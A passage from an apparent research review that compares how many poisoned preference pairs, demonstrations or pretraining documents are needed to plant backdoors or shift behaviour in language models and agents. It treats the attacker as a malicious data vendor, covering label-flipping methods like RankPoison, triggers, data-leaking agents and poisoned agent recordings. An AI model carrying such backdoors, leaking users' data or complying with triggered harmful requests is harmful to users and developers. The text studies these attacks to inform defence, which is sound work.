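PPO seems to make the backdoor generalize. The researchers used SFT alone to train 7B models on the same poisoned data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Those models did not acquire a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts and subjects.

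Baumgärtner and colleagues offer more direct evidence that an attack depends on what the language model already writes. They replaced PPO with best-of-N, a simpler method. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on the chosen answers. They ran this cycle three times for each of 24 combinations of subject, tone and dataset.

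The attack succeeded whenever the language model mentioned the subject in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first cycle. With one exception, every successful attack had a reward model that preferred the promotional answer in at least 82.8% of comparisons. These cut-offs come from one set of runs and may not hold elsewhere, but they fit the explanation above, since a reward model can only pick a promotional answer if the language model has written one.

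The promotional answers in this experiment were also in the SFT data, so the language model had already begun learning to produce them before preference training. The 2,000 and 3,500 pairs are therefore not thresholds for preference data alone.

### Shifting ordinary answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers containing the desired mention kept growing and reached at least 10% after three cycles. By that standard, 18 of the 24 combinations succeeded. Favourable mentions became much more common than unfavourable ones. They appeared in at least 95% of answers for all six subjects on HH-RLHF and for four of the six on the Reddit data. In five of the unfavourable combinations, the mention ended up in 3% of answers or fewer.

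A real attacker would probably not want a rate of 95%, because users would soon notice a chatbot that praised Coca Cola in nearly every answer. The researchers describe some of their attacks as over-aggressive for this reason. They suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they did not test this.

Longer answers would be harder to notice, and they cost users money because commercial services commonly charge by the token. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RankPoison, an attack designed to make a model's answers longer. It changes only the labels, so an annotator who only ranks answers could carry it out. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested it with PPO on LLaMA-7B, a predecessor of the Llama 2 models, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 330,000 pairs labeled for harmlessness.

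RankPoison uses three steps to choose which preference labels to flip. It starts with pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those whose answers get the most similar scores from a clean reward model, up to 25% of the dataset, so that flipping their labels does little damage to the model's safety. It then flips the labels of the pairs with the greatest difference in length, up to the chosen poisoning rate.

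Poisoning 5% of the pairs, or about 16,500, lengthened the average answer by 36%, from 63.1 to 85.6 tokens. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the unpoisoned one to 73.1% of the test prompts. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Skipping the last two steps and flipping randomly chosen pairs in which the shorter answer had won produced longer answers to only 57.1% of the prompts and raised the share of harmful answers to 13.7%.

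Wang and colleagues also tried rates of 1%, 3%, 10% and 20%. The attack failed at 1% and worked at 3%, or about 9,900 pairs. This is the clearest measurement of a lower limit on the poisoning rate needed to shift behaviour through PPO.

Poisoning changed the reward model surprisingly little. The clean model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs and the poisoned one in 50.2%, so the poisoning only removed the model's tendency to favour short answers. Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% attack changed the reward model far more but did not affect the finished language model.

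The likely reason is that whenever a model writes several answers, one of them is longest, so PPO can reward length from the start. If the target behaviour is rare, PPO has far fewer examples to reward. The same may be true of other features of style. In another test, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

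They also tried to turn the attack into a backdoor by flipping labels only on questions that contained the word "How". This worked only partly. In 70.2% of cases, the poisoned model gave longer answers to such questions than the unpoisoned model did, but its answers to other questions also grew, from an average of 62.3 tokens to 71.1.

RankPoison worked about equally well on a 13B model. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, it produced longer answers to 69.1% of prompts, while random label flipping failed, producing longer answers to only 42.7%. The attacker doesn't need the developer's reward model, because a public classifier of harmful text did the filtering just as well.

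However, the attacker needs to choose pairs from the whole dataset, which a vendor cannot do. At a rate of 5%, RankPoison flips one in five of the pairs that pass its filter. If those pairs were spread evenly among vendors, a vendor that supplied 30% of the dataset would have suitable pairs amounting to only 7.5% of the dataset. It would have to flip two thirds of them to reach 5%, or two fifths to reach 3%. Using up the suitable pairs seems to weaken the attack, since fewer answers grew longer at rates above 5%, which the researchers attribute to the narrower choice of pairs. The 3% threshold is therefore probably too low for a vendor with a modest share.

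### Poisoning without a reward model

One might expect DPO to have a lower threshold, since it has no reward model for the poison to pass through. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *GREAT* and concluded that DPO was more vulnerable, as Pathmanathan and colleagues had reported earlier that year.

Dutta and colleagues wanted to train a model to help with violent requests when the user sounded angry. They generated thousands of angry sentences, grouped them by similarity and picked a representative from each group. They added the chosen sentences to violent prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and flipped the labels. For comparison, they ran the same attack with Rando and Tramèr's fixed trigger word. They tested both attacks at poisoning rates of 1% (about 425 pairs) and 10%.

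The table gives the results for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. The researchers tested the angry-sentence attack with sentences that had not appeared in training.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR with DPO | ASR with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Fixed word | 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Angry sentences | 1% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| Angry sentences | 10% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

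The gap between DPO and PPO is at most 7 percentage points, and in one row it is reversed. This supports the claim that DPO is somewhat easier to poison but gives no reason to expect DPO's threshold to be several times lower than PPO's.

The effect of adding more poison varied greatly between models. Under DPO, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% increased the fixed word's attack success rate from 45.0% to 81.2% on Meta's OPT-1.3B and from 71.0% to 87.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, but made almost no difference on Gemma-2B. The same poisoning rate can therefore produce a strong attack on one model and a mediocre one on another, even with identical data.

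The PPO results are hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's threshold. Rando and Tramèr needed 5% for a general backdoor, whereas Dutta and colleagues obtained an ASR above 60% with the same word at 1%, the lowest rate they tested. This may be partly because the newer attack covers only violent requests, and the murder experiment showed that narrow attacks need less poison. The measures also differ. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether each answer was harmful, while Rando and Tramèr compared reward scores, which may make a moderate effect harder to see. Dutta and colleagues also chose their training settings in trial runs with the fixed-word attack, which could have favoured it.

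It is also unclear how much of the measured ASR the trigger caused. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with the fixed word at 1%, then tested it with angry sentences, which were not its trigger. It still gave harmful answers to 47.8% of violent requests. With the fixed word, the rate was 71.0%, or 23 points higher. The difference was about 20 points for the two models trained with PPO. Much of the measured ASR may therefore reflect a general willingness to answer violent requests, which the poison could have increased or the models could have had already.

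In another DPO experiment, much more poison had a smaller effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies poisoned training data that raises a model's benchmark scores, but it also includes a test with preference pairs. The trigger was any question about AI, and the target behaviour was an unrequested negative opinion of AI. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer contained such an opinion and the rejected answer gave similar information without it.

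They adapted their procedure from PoisonBench, a set of tests by Fu and colleagues (2025) for attacks through preference data. They took versions of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B that had already gone through SFT on clean data and trained them with DPO on HH-RLHF pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. They then measured which answer in each poisoned training pair the model assigned a higher probability, and how often it expressed a negative opinion when it answered new questions about AI.

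| Model | Favoured the poisoned answer, before | After | Negative opinions on new questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly, but it had a much smaller effect on what they wrote. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO's objective rewards a larger gap between the two answers and does not directly reward writing the preferred one.

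For example, suppose a model gives the poisoned answer a log-probability of −40 and the clean answer −38, so the clean answer is more likely. Training could change these to −41 and −60. The poisoned answer would then be far more likely than the clean one, even though the model had become less likely to write it. The clean answer's lost probability would have gone to other wordings, most of which might contain no opinion about AI.

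This result comes from one run per model, so part of the difference between 30% and 7% could be chance. It is still far from the ASR of 45% to 71% that Dutta and colleagues reported with a tenth of the poisoning rate. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned the SFT data, while Wu and colleagues started from models with clean SFT. The target behaviors differed too. Most models comply with requests all the time, but Pythia and Qwen volunteered a negative opinion of AI in only 1% of answers before the attack.

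However, rare behaviours are not always hard to plant through DPO. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images, aiming to make them identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, describe red cars as blue and mistake red traffic lights for green. Models trained on clean data made these mistakes at most 1% of the time.

The poisoned pairs in this attack have correct labels and accurate answers. The attacker changes only the pixels of the images, too slightly for most people to notice, so that training on a picture of a green light affects how the model answers questions about red ones. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen3-VL-2B for this attack and for ordinary label flipping, averaged over three runs.

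| Target | Poisoning rate | ASR, altered images | ASR, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump identified as Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Red car described as blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Red light mistaken for green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The last column matters more for a vendor. Calculating the changes to the images requires the weights of the model that the developer is about to train, which a vendor to a closed developer would not normally have. Anyone who labels pairs can flip labels, and here that worked about as well as changing the images.

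These attacks probably succeed at low poisoning rates because the questions have very few plausible answers. If training makes "red" less probable as the colour of a traffic light, most of the lost probability goes to "green". The made-up example above does not apply here, since there are hardly any other wordings that could become more probable instead.

The narrow subject may also make the attack easier. A few honest pairs about traffic lights would weaken the effect of the poisoned ones, but there would be no honest pairs if the attacking vendor supplied all the data on that subject. A specialised vendor with a small overall share could therefore supply 2% of the dataset for an attack of this kind.

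### Results by type of outcome

The final table separates the three outcomes. Some of the rates are the lowest tested, so the attack might also work at lower ones. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the rate and the dataset size. A vendor that supplied 30% of the relevant pairs would have to corrupt 1.7% of its deliveries to reach a rate of 0.5%, 3.3% to reach 1%, 10% to reach 3%, and a third to reach 10%.

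| Outcome | Experiment | Model and training | Data counted | Rate and count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted reward model | Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B | 42,500 harmlessness pairs | 0.5% (212) | Accuracy with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5% |
| Corrupted reward model | Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 3B | 44,000 helpfulness pairs | 4.6% (2,000) | Preferred promotional answers 87.8% of the time |
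| Corrupted reward model | Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 3B | 349,000 Reddit pairs | 1% (3,500) | Preferred promotional answers 89.8% of the time |
| Backdoor in finished model | Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B and 13B, PPO | 42,500 harmlessness pairs | 5% (about 2,127) | Harmful answers on any subject |
| Backdoor in finished model | Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B, PPO | 42,500 harmlessness pairs | 3% (about 1,276) | Harmful answers, mainly about murder |
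| Backdoor in finished model | Dutta and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B, DPO | Harmlessness pairs | 1% (about 425) | ASR of 71.0% on violent requests with a fixed word |
| Backdoor in finished model | Dutta and colleagues | Gemma, 2B, PPO | Harmlessness pairs | 1% (about 425) | ASR of 62.5% on violent requests with a fixed word |
| Backdoor in finished model | Wu and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8B, and Qwen2.5, 7B, DPO | HH-RLHF pairs | 10% | ASR of 30% and 7% for negative opinions of AI |
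| Behaviour shift | Wang and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B, PPO | 330,000 harmlessness pairs | 3% (about 9,900) | Longer answers to most prompts |
| Behaviour shift | Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 11B, best-of-N | The two datasets above | 4.6% (2,000) and 1% (3,500) | Promotion or criticism of a subject in 18 of 24 attempts |
| Behaviour shift | Jian and Yang | Qwen3-VL, 2B, DPO | Preference pairs with images | 2% | Red lights mistaken for green 98.0% of the time |

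## Thresholds measured for poisoned demonstrations and pretraining text

A demonstration gives an attacker more control than a preference pair, because the attacker can write out the unwanted behaviour in full instead of waiting for the model to produce it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should therefore need less poison than preference training. Several experiments have planted a backdoor with around 100 poisoned demonstrations, but some of their datasets held only a few thousand examples, so 100 was at least 2% of the total.

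### A hundred examples in a small dataset

The figure of 100 comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), in which Wan, Wallace and colleagues trained versions of Google's T5 model with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They used ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half for judging the sentiment of a text and half for detecting toxic language. The goal of the attack was to make the model classify any text that mentioned a chosen name, such as James Bond, as positive.

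The researchers spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples evenly over five of the ten datasets. The stronger version of the attack relied mainly on false labels, such as "positive" for a negative text about James Bond. They then tested the models on 13 new tasks, using negative texts that contained the name. On average, the 3B and 11B models misclassified nearly all of these texts. As few as 100 poisoned examples had a consistent effect.

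A hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data, and 4% of each dataset that contained poison. The models trained on every example ten times, including the poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3B model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the 770M model.

In another version of the attack, every label is correct, so a vendor could deliver the examples without mislabelling any. The attacker picks positive texts that mention the name often but that a language model classifies as negative. The attacker uses a separate model to choose them and does not need access to the developer's model.

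These models only had to choose between a few fixed labels, which is an easier test than getting a chatbot to write something harmful. Researchers later tried that too.

### Complying with harmful requests

Souly and colleagues poisoned SFT data as well as pretraining text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless three invented Latin-sounding words followed the request. They ran some of the same tests on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

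Each dataset for Llama combined three kinds of example:

- ordinary questions with ordinary answers
- harmful questions with refusals
- harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer

Each dataset contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, and the model saw each example once. In one run, 100 of the 1,000 examples were poisoned. The resulting model complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all those without it. It refused 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger.

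The researchers summarised their Llama runs with a formula fitted to the dataset size N and the poison count k:

ASR = 0.86 × N^(−q), where q = 0.86^k

Each additional poisoned example makes q smaller, which brings N^(−q) closer to 1 and raises the ASR. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, the formula gives these estimates:

| Poisoned examples | Share of dataset | Estimated ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
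| 20 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 86% |

The formula is only an approximation. It cannot give an ASR above 86%, but the run with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit their data. The formula still indicates that most of the increase happens between 10 and 30 examples.

GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models, so the reason is unclear. In a separate test, the researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when the trigger was present. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

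The count also depended on the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each example changes the model. At the highest rate tested, 20 poisoned examples were enough to exceed 80%, while at the lowest it took 90. The developer chooses this setting and a vendor would not normally know it, so a vendor that wanted to be confident of success would have to deliver more than the minimum.

The Llama data had one refusal for every poisoned example, so half of its harmful questions always carried the trigger. A commercial safety dataset would probably contain far more refusals. Sanderson and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would make little difference, since their attack worked with only 2% of the refusal examples poisoned. From the other examples, the model learns to refuse requests without the trigger, which does not contradict what it learns from the poisoned ones.

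### Agents that leak private data

Developers also train models on demonstrations of actions. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned recordings of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. One scenario is close to what a malicious vendor could do: the attacker poses as a data provider and sells poisoned recordings to the developer. In these recordings, the agent sends private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appears.

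The researchers tested two kinds of agent. A shop assistant that used software tools to handle customers' requests learned from 4,000 examples. A web agent learned from 45,000 examples, each pairing a web page with the agent's next action. The table gives the results for the shop assistant, based on a 7B version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and for the web agent.

| Agent | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | ASR |
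|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Shop assistant | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| Shop assistant | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| Shop assistant | 200 | 5% | 99.68% |
| Web agent | 225 | 0.5% | Above 0% |
| Web agent | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

For the shop assistant, 80 poisoned examples would have achieved almost nothing, while 100 would have made the attack work nearly every time. Small changes in training could shift the point where this sharp jump occurs. For the web agent, 225 poisoned examples was the smallest number that produced any success, so the practical threshold lies between 225 and 454.

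The web agent needed more poisoned examples than the shop assistant but a lower poisoning rate. The two also differed in task, trigger and data, so this comparison cannot show whether the count or the rate matters more.

The choice of trigger made a large difference. The web agent's usual trigger was text that read like a normal accessibility label on a web page. When Boisvert and colleagues replaced it with a 100-token string of random-looking identifiers, the ASR at a 5% poisoning rate fell from 98.2% to 8.4%. A 25% rate raised it to only 59.0%. An attacker with a badly chosen trigger could therefore poison more than 2,000 examples with little effect.

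The intended behaviour also affects how easily a developer would notice the poisoning. Agents poisoned to leak data could still finish their tasks normally, and they completed about as many as clean agents. The researchers also trained a web agent to go to an attacker's website when it saw the trigger. At a 5% poisoning rate, this attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which any developer would notice.

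Larger models were no more resistant to poisoning. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack on the shop assistant succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Wan and colleagues' results also suggest that size doesn't protect a model. These findings give no reason to expect that commercial models, which are larger still, would need more poisoned demonstrations, although none of the experiments tested a model trained from scratch at that scale.

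### Slanted answers on a chosen subject

Backdoors suit an attacker who can insert the trigger later, but someone who wants to influence public opinion would want ordinary users to see the effect. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 express a positive or negative view of abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In several of their attacks, the subject itself is the trigger, so anyone who asks about it gets a slanted answer, which is close to a behaviour shift.

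The researchers had another model score how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The unpoisoned 7B model scored 0.13 on every subject. The table gives the average score for the three subjects after training on negative answers.

| Source of the slanted answers and training method | 5% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SFT | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 itself, SFT | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
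| Llama 2 itself, DPO | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

With demonstrations from GPT-4, a 5% poisoning rate had as much effect as training only on poisoned data. Since 5% was the lowest rate tested, the threshold could be well below it. With Llama 2's own answers, SFT had no effect even when half of the data were poisoned. Das and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers worked better because they were of higher quality. The two attacks also used different training procedures, which could account for part of the difference.

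If quality is the reason, we can learn little about an attack of this kind from the poisoning rate alone. A vendor whose experts write persuasive, well-informed answers might need much less poison than a careless vendor. The scores behind the DPO average also varied widely by topic. At 5%, the score rose to 0.61 for Biden but only to 0.17 for abortion.

Attempts to make the model more positive barely worked, lowering its score from 0.13 to 0.10 at best. The model was already so positive that there was little left to change, which is another reason a threshold for one attitude may not apply to its opposite.

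Das and colleagues tested such high rates because they assume that the attacker is the developer. But a vendor could also write slanted demonstrations, since this requires no access to the developer's systems. A vendor could not carry out another of the paper's attacks, EmbedX, which adjusts the model's internal representations of the trigger words.

An attack may also reach subjects that the vendor does not cover. In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker changes only a demonstration's reasoning, the written steps before the final answer, leaving the question and its correct answer unchanged. In one example, altered reasoning about organic chemistry leads the model to recommend a particular product when a user asks about online privacy.

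The attack succeeded on more than 70% of targeted questions in tests on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The poisoned data also improved scores on three standard reasoning benchmarks by 10% to 15%, so a developer would have had a reason to keep the data.

If poisoned chemistry data can affect advice about privacy, a vendor that supplied no privacy data could still influence that advice. The developer would therefore have to consider the vendor's share of all the reasoning demonstrations as well as its share within a single field.

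Both attacks target a chosen subject, so neither gives a threshold for changing the model's answers on every subject. RankPoison's 3% is a closer guide to that, although it applies to preference pairs and answer length.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

Pretraining researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues reported that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor, according to Souly and colleagues. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% would be 6 billion tokens, far more than a vendor of human writing is likely to supply to one developer.

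Souly and colleagues' own result was far more worrying. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Of these, 36, including all the 7B and 13B models, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount a common rule recommends for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. For the 13B models, that was about 260 billion tokens. The other 36 were 600M and 2B models that received about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

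Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then continued with the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To check whether the model wrote gibberish after the trigger, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The increase exceeded 200 for every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. As a share of training data, the threshold is about 22 times lower for the larger model.

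A different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, seems to have needed more poisoned text. The researchers continued the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on text that made this switch. In one test they used batches of 1,024 poisoned sequences, and the backdoor was strong after four batches. That is about 4,100 poisoned sequences, or 16 times as many as the 250 documents. A smaller number could work, because the researchers found that poison is less efficient when so much of it is packed into each batch.

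GPT-3.5-turbo learned a similar switch to German after training on 50 to 90 demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the model and training method are different, but it suggests that one poisoned demonstration in supervised fine-tuning can have much more effect than one poisoned document in pretraining.

### A harder behaviour to plant

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent write commands to download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered a trigger. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then trained each one further on clean data using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

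The experiments used two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual punctuation that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers.

An attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The table gives results after all training was complete. The runs below 0.1% were not repeated, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

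| Model | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| 4B | Rare | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 1.7B | Rare | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | Rare | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | Rare | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| 4B | Ordinary | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

The measure favors the attacker. On a single attempt, the 4B model produced the command for 50.9% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. At poisoning rates below 0.1%, the attack almost never worked, except in the 1.7B run at 0.025%. It worked more often in that run than the 4.0% average for the same model and trigger at 0.1%. Results varied widely between repeated runs, so this exception may be due to chance.

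With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model and trigger that Hu and colleagues tested. Their experiment differs from Souly and colleagues' in several ways, which may explain why the results appear to conflict.

The most obvious difference is the behaviour the model has to learn. A model that writes gibberish doesn't have to produce any specific tokens, whereas the agent has to reproduce a particular web address and command exactly. A poisoned document in the gibberish experiment also contained hundreds of tokens of the unwanted behaviour, while one in Hu and colleagues' experiment contained a short command surrounded by ordinary prose.

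The documents also differed in length, averaging 1,680 tokens in the gibberish experiment and, judging by the poisoning rates, about 200 in the agent experiment. So 250 of the longer documents contain about as many tokens as 2,100 of the shorter ones. The difference in length does not explain the contrast, because 2,500 of the shorter documents still had almost no effect. But a threshold given as a number of documents is incomplete without their length.

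Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish at the end of pretraining, while Hu and colleagues' final results came after three more stages of clean training. Those stages may have removed a backdoor learned in pretraining, which could explain some of the difference between the results. Testing the agents earlier would not have shown whether this happened, because a model that has not yet learned the format of a conversation rarely writes the command.

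How the poison was written also mattered. The results in the table come from documents that state in prose that the trigger calls for the command. With those documents, the ASR for the 4B model with the ordinary trigger was 92.7%, but it was only 3.2% with sample conversations that showed an agent obeying the trigger.

The figure of 250 should therefore be used only for the behaviour it was measured for. For the more complex attack on the 4B model with an ordinary trigger, 250 documents failed and about 500,000 succeeded, and the researchers tested nothing in between. The threshold could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range. The experiment also doesn't show that a rate of 0.1% is required, because every lower rate also means a smaller count.

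Some complex behaviours need far fewer than hundreds of thousands of items. Boisvert and colleagues used 100 poisoned demonstrations to make an agent leak data, which is also a specific action with a specific destination. However, their attack took place during SFT, when the model was learning the same task in which the trigger would appear. This is usually the more relevant situation for a vendor.

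### What a vendor could deliver

A vendor that writes both prompts and answers, as InstructGPT's contractors mostly did for SFT, can put a trigger and the intended response in a single demonstration. If it writes only the answers, it can still slant them.

The table shows how much of its own work a vendor supplying 30% of the dataset would have to corrupt. Each figure is based on an amount of poison that worked in the experiment, which is not always the smallest amount that would work.

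| Experiment | Poison in the dataset | Required fraction f | What the vendor would have to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 100 of about 5,000 | 6.7% | Labelled texts that mention a chosen name |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | 100 of 1,000 | 33% | Harmful requests with a trigger, and harmful answers |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 90 of 100,000 | 0.3% | Questions with a trigger, and answers in German |
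| Boisvert and colleagues, shop assistant | 100 of 4,000 | 8.3% | Recordings of an agent that leaks data |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web agent | 454 of 45,000 | 3.4% | Web pages with a hidden trigger, and actions that leak data |
| Das and colleagues, GPT-4 answers | 5% | 16.7% | Negative answers on a chosen subject |

The counts in the first five rows range from 90 to 454, but f ranges from 0.3% to 33%, mainly because the datasets differ so much in size. If an attack's success depends on the count, a vendor supplying a developer that has millions of demonstrations would need to corrupt far less than 0.3% of its own work. The larger values of f are the better guide if success depends on the rate.

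The pretraining results are less relevant to vendors, because few of them supply web text. They show that a very small proportion of the data can sometimes plant a backdoor, but they don't establish a threshold for demonstrations. They would apply more directly to a company that sells documents in bulk, which could easily include 250 poisoned documents in a delivery. Even the 500,000 documents that worked in Hu and colleagues' experiment amount to only about 100 million tokens, though nobody has shown that that many documents would be enough in a much larger corpus.

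A vendor could also poison demonstrations that it did not write. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in a software tool or a web page, recorded a capable model using it, and trained a smaller model on the recordings. In some recordings, the capable model obeyed the instructions and leaked data. For the shop assistant, 200 of the 4,000 training examples were poisoned in this way, and they raised the smaller model's rate of leaking data in tests with the same instructions from 17% to 100%. For the web agent, 1,242 poisoned examples out of 54,000 raised the rate from 41% to 92%.

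A vendor that sells simulated environments could use this method without supplying any demonstrations. The developer would record the examples as its own model's output, so the vendor's share would appear to be zero. But the relevant share is the fraction of the developer's recordings that were made in that vendor's environments.

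## Choosing between a percentage and a count

Rando and Tramèr poisoned 2,127 preference pairs, or 5% of the data, in their experiment, and the backdoor reached the finished model. Anyone who applies that result to a larger dataset has to decide whether to carry over the 5% or the 2,127. The table uses both figures for a vendor that supplies 30% of the pairs in each of three datasets: the harmlessness pairs that Rando and Tramèr used, all of HH-RLHF, and the comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2.

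| Dataset | Pairs | 2,127 pairs as a share | 5% as a count | f if the count decides | f if the rate decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness pairs | about 42,500 | 5% | 2,127 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| All of HH-RLHF | about 162,000 | 1.3% | about 8,100 | 4.4% | 16.7% |
| Meta's comparisons | 1,418,091 | 0.15% | about 71,000 | 0.5% | 16.7% |

If the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned pairs, the vendor would have to corrupt one in 200 of its pairs in Meta's dataset. If it depends on their percentage, the vendor would have to corrupt one in six, or 33 times as many. That ratio grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. A vendor that supplied only 3% of the comparisons could not poison 5% of the dataset, but it could supply 2,127 poisoned pairs by corrupting one in 20 of its own.

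The same percentage can also mean very different counts in different experiments. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes two poisoned datasets for 8B Llama models. About 5% of each was poisoned, which came to 13,680 pairs in the DPO dataset and 87,000 responses in the SFT dataset, more than six times as many.

In most experiments, researchers keep the dataset at one size and change only the number of poisoned examples. The percentage and the count then rise together, so the results cannot show which one matters. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the count fixed and add clean data.

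### Adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison

Souly and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and varied the number of poisoned examples separately. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the dataset was a hundred times larger. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, both for harmful requests and for the switch to German.

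Clean data did have a slight effect on Llama. Solving the researchers' fitted formula for an ASR of 50% gives the number of poisoned examples needed at each size:

| Dataset size | Poisoned examples needed | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

The rate falls more than 80-fold while the count rises by about a fifth. According to the formula, the count grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is almost no growth. But other formulas could fit the data, so this one is a poor guide to datasets of many millions.

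This test is also limited by the kind of clean data it used. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so all the additional data consisted of ordinary questions and answers, which have little to do with whether the model should comply with a harmful request. The result shows that unrelated data barely dilutes the poison, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developer added thousands of refusals. However, Sanderson and colleagues' attack still worked at a ratio of about 49 to one.

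### Density and timing

The evidence from pretraining is less direct, because in Souly and colleagues' main runs the larger models also received more data. But they also trained their 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of text, which varied the clean data fourfold at each model size. The attack was about equally effective across these amounts.

The researchers tested a wider range of poisoning rates by continuing the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point, in batches of 1,024 text sequences. They made 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in a poisoned batch malicious, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Across all the runs in this comparison, the overall poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences, even if one had been trained on far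 more clean text.

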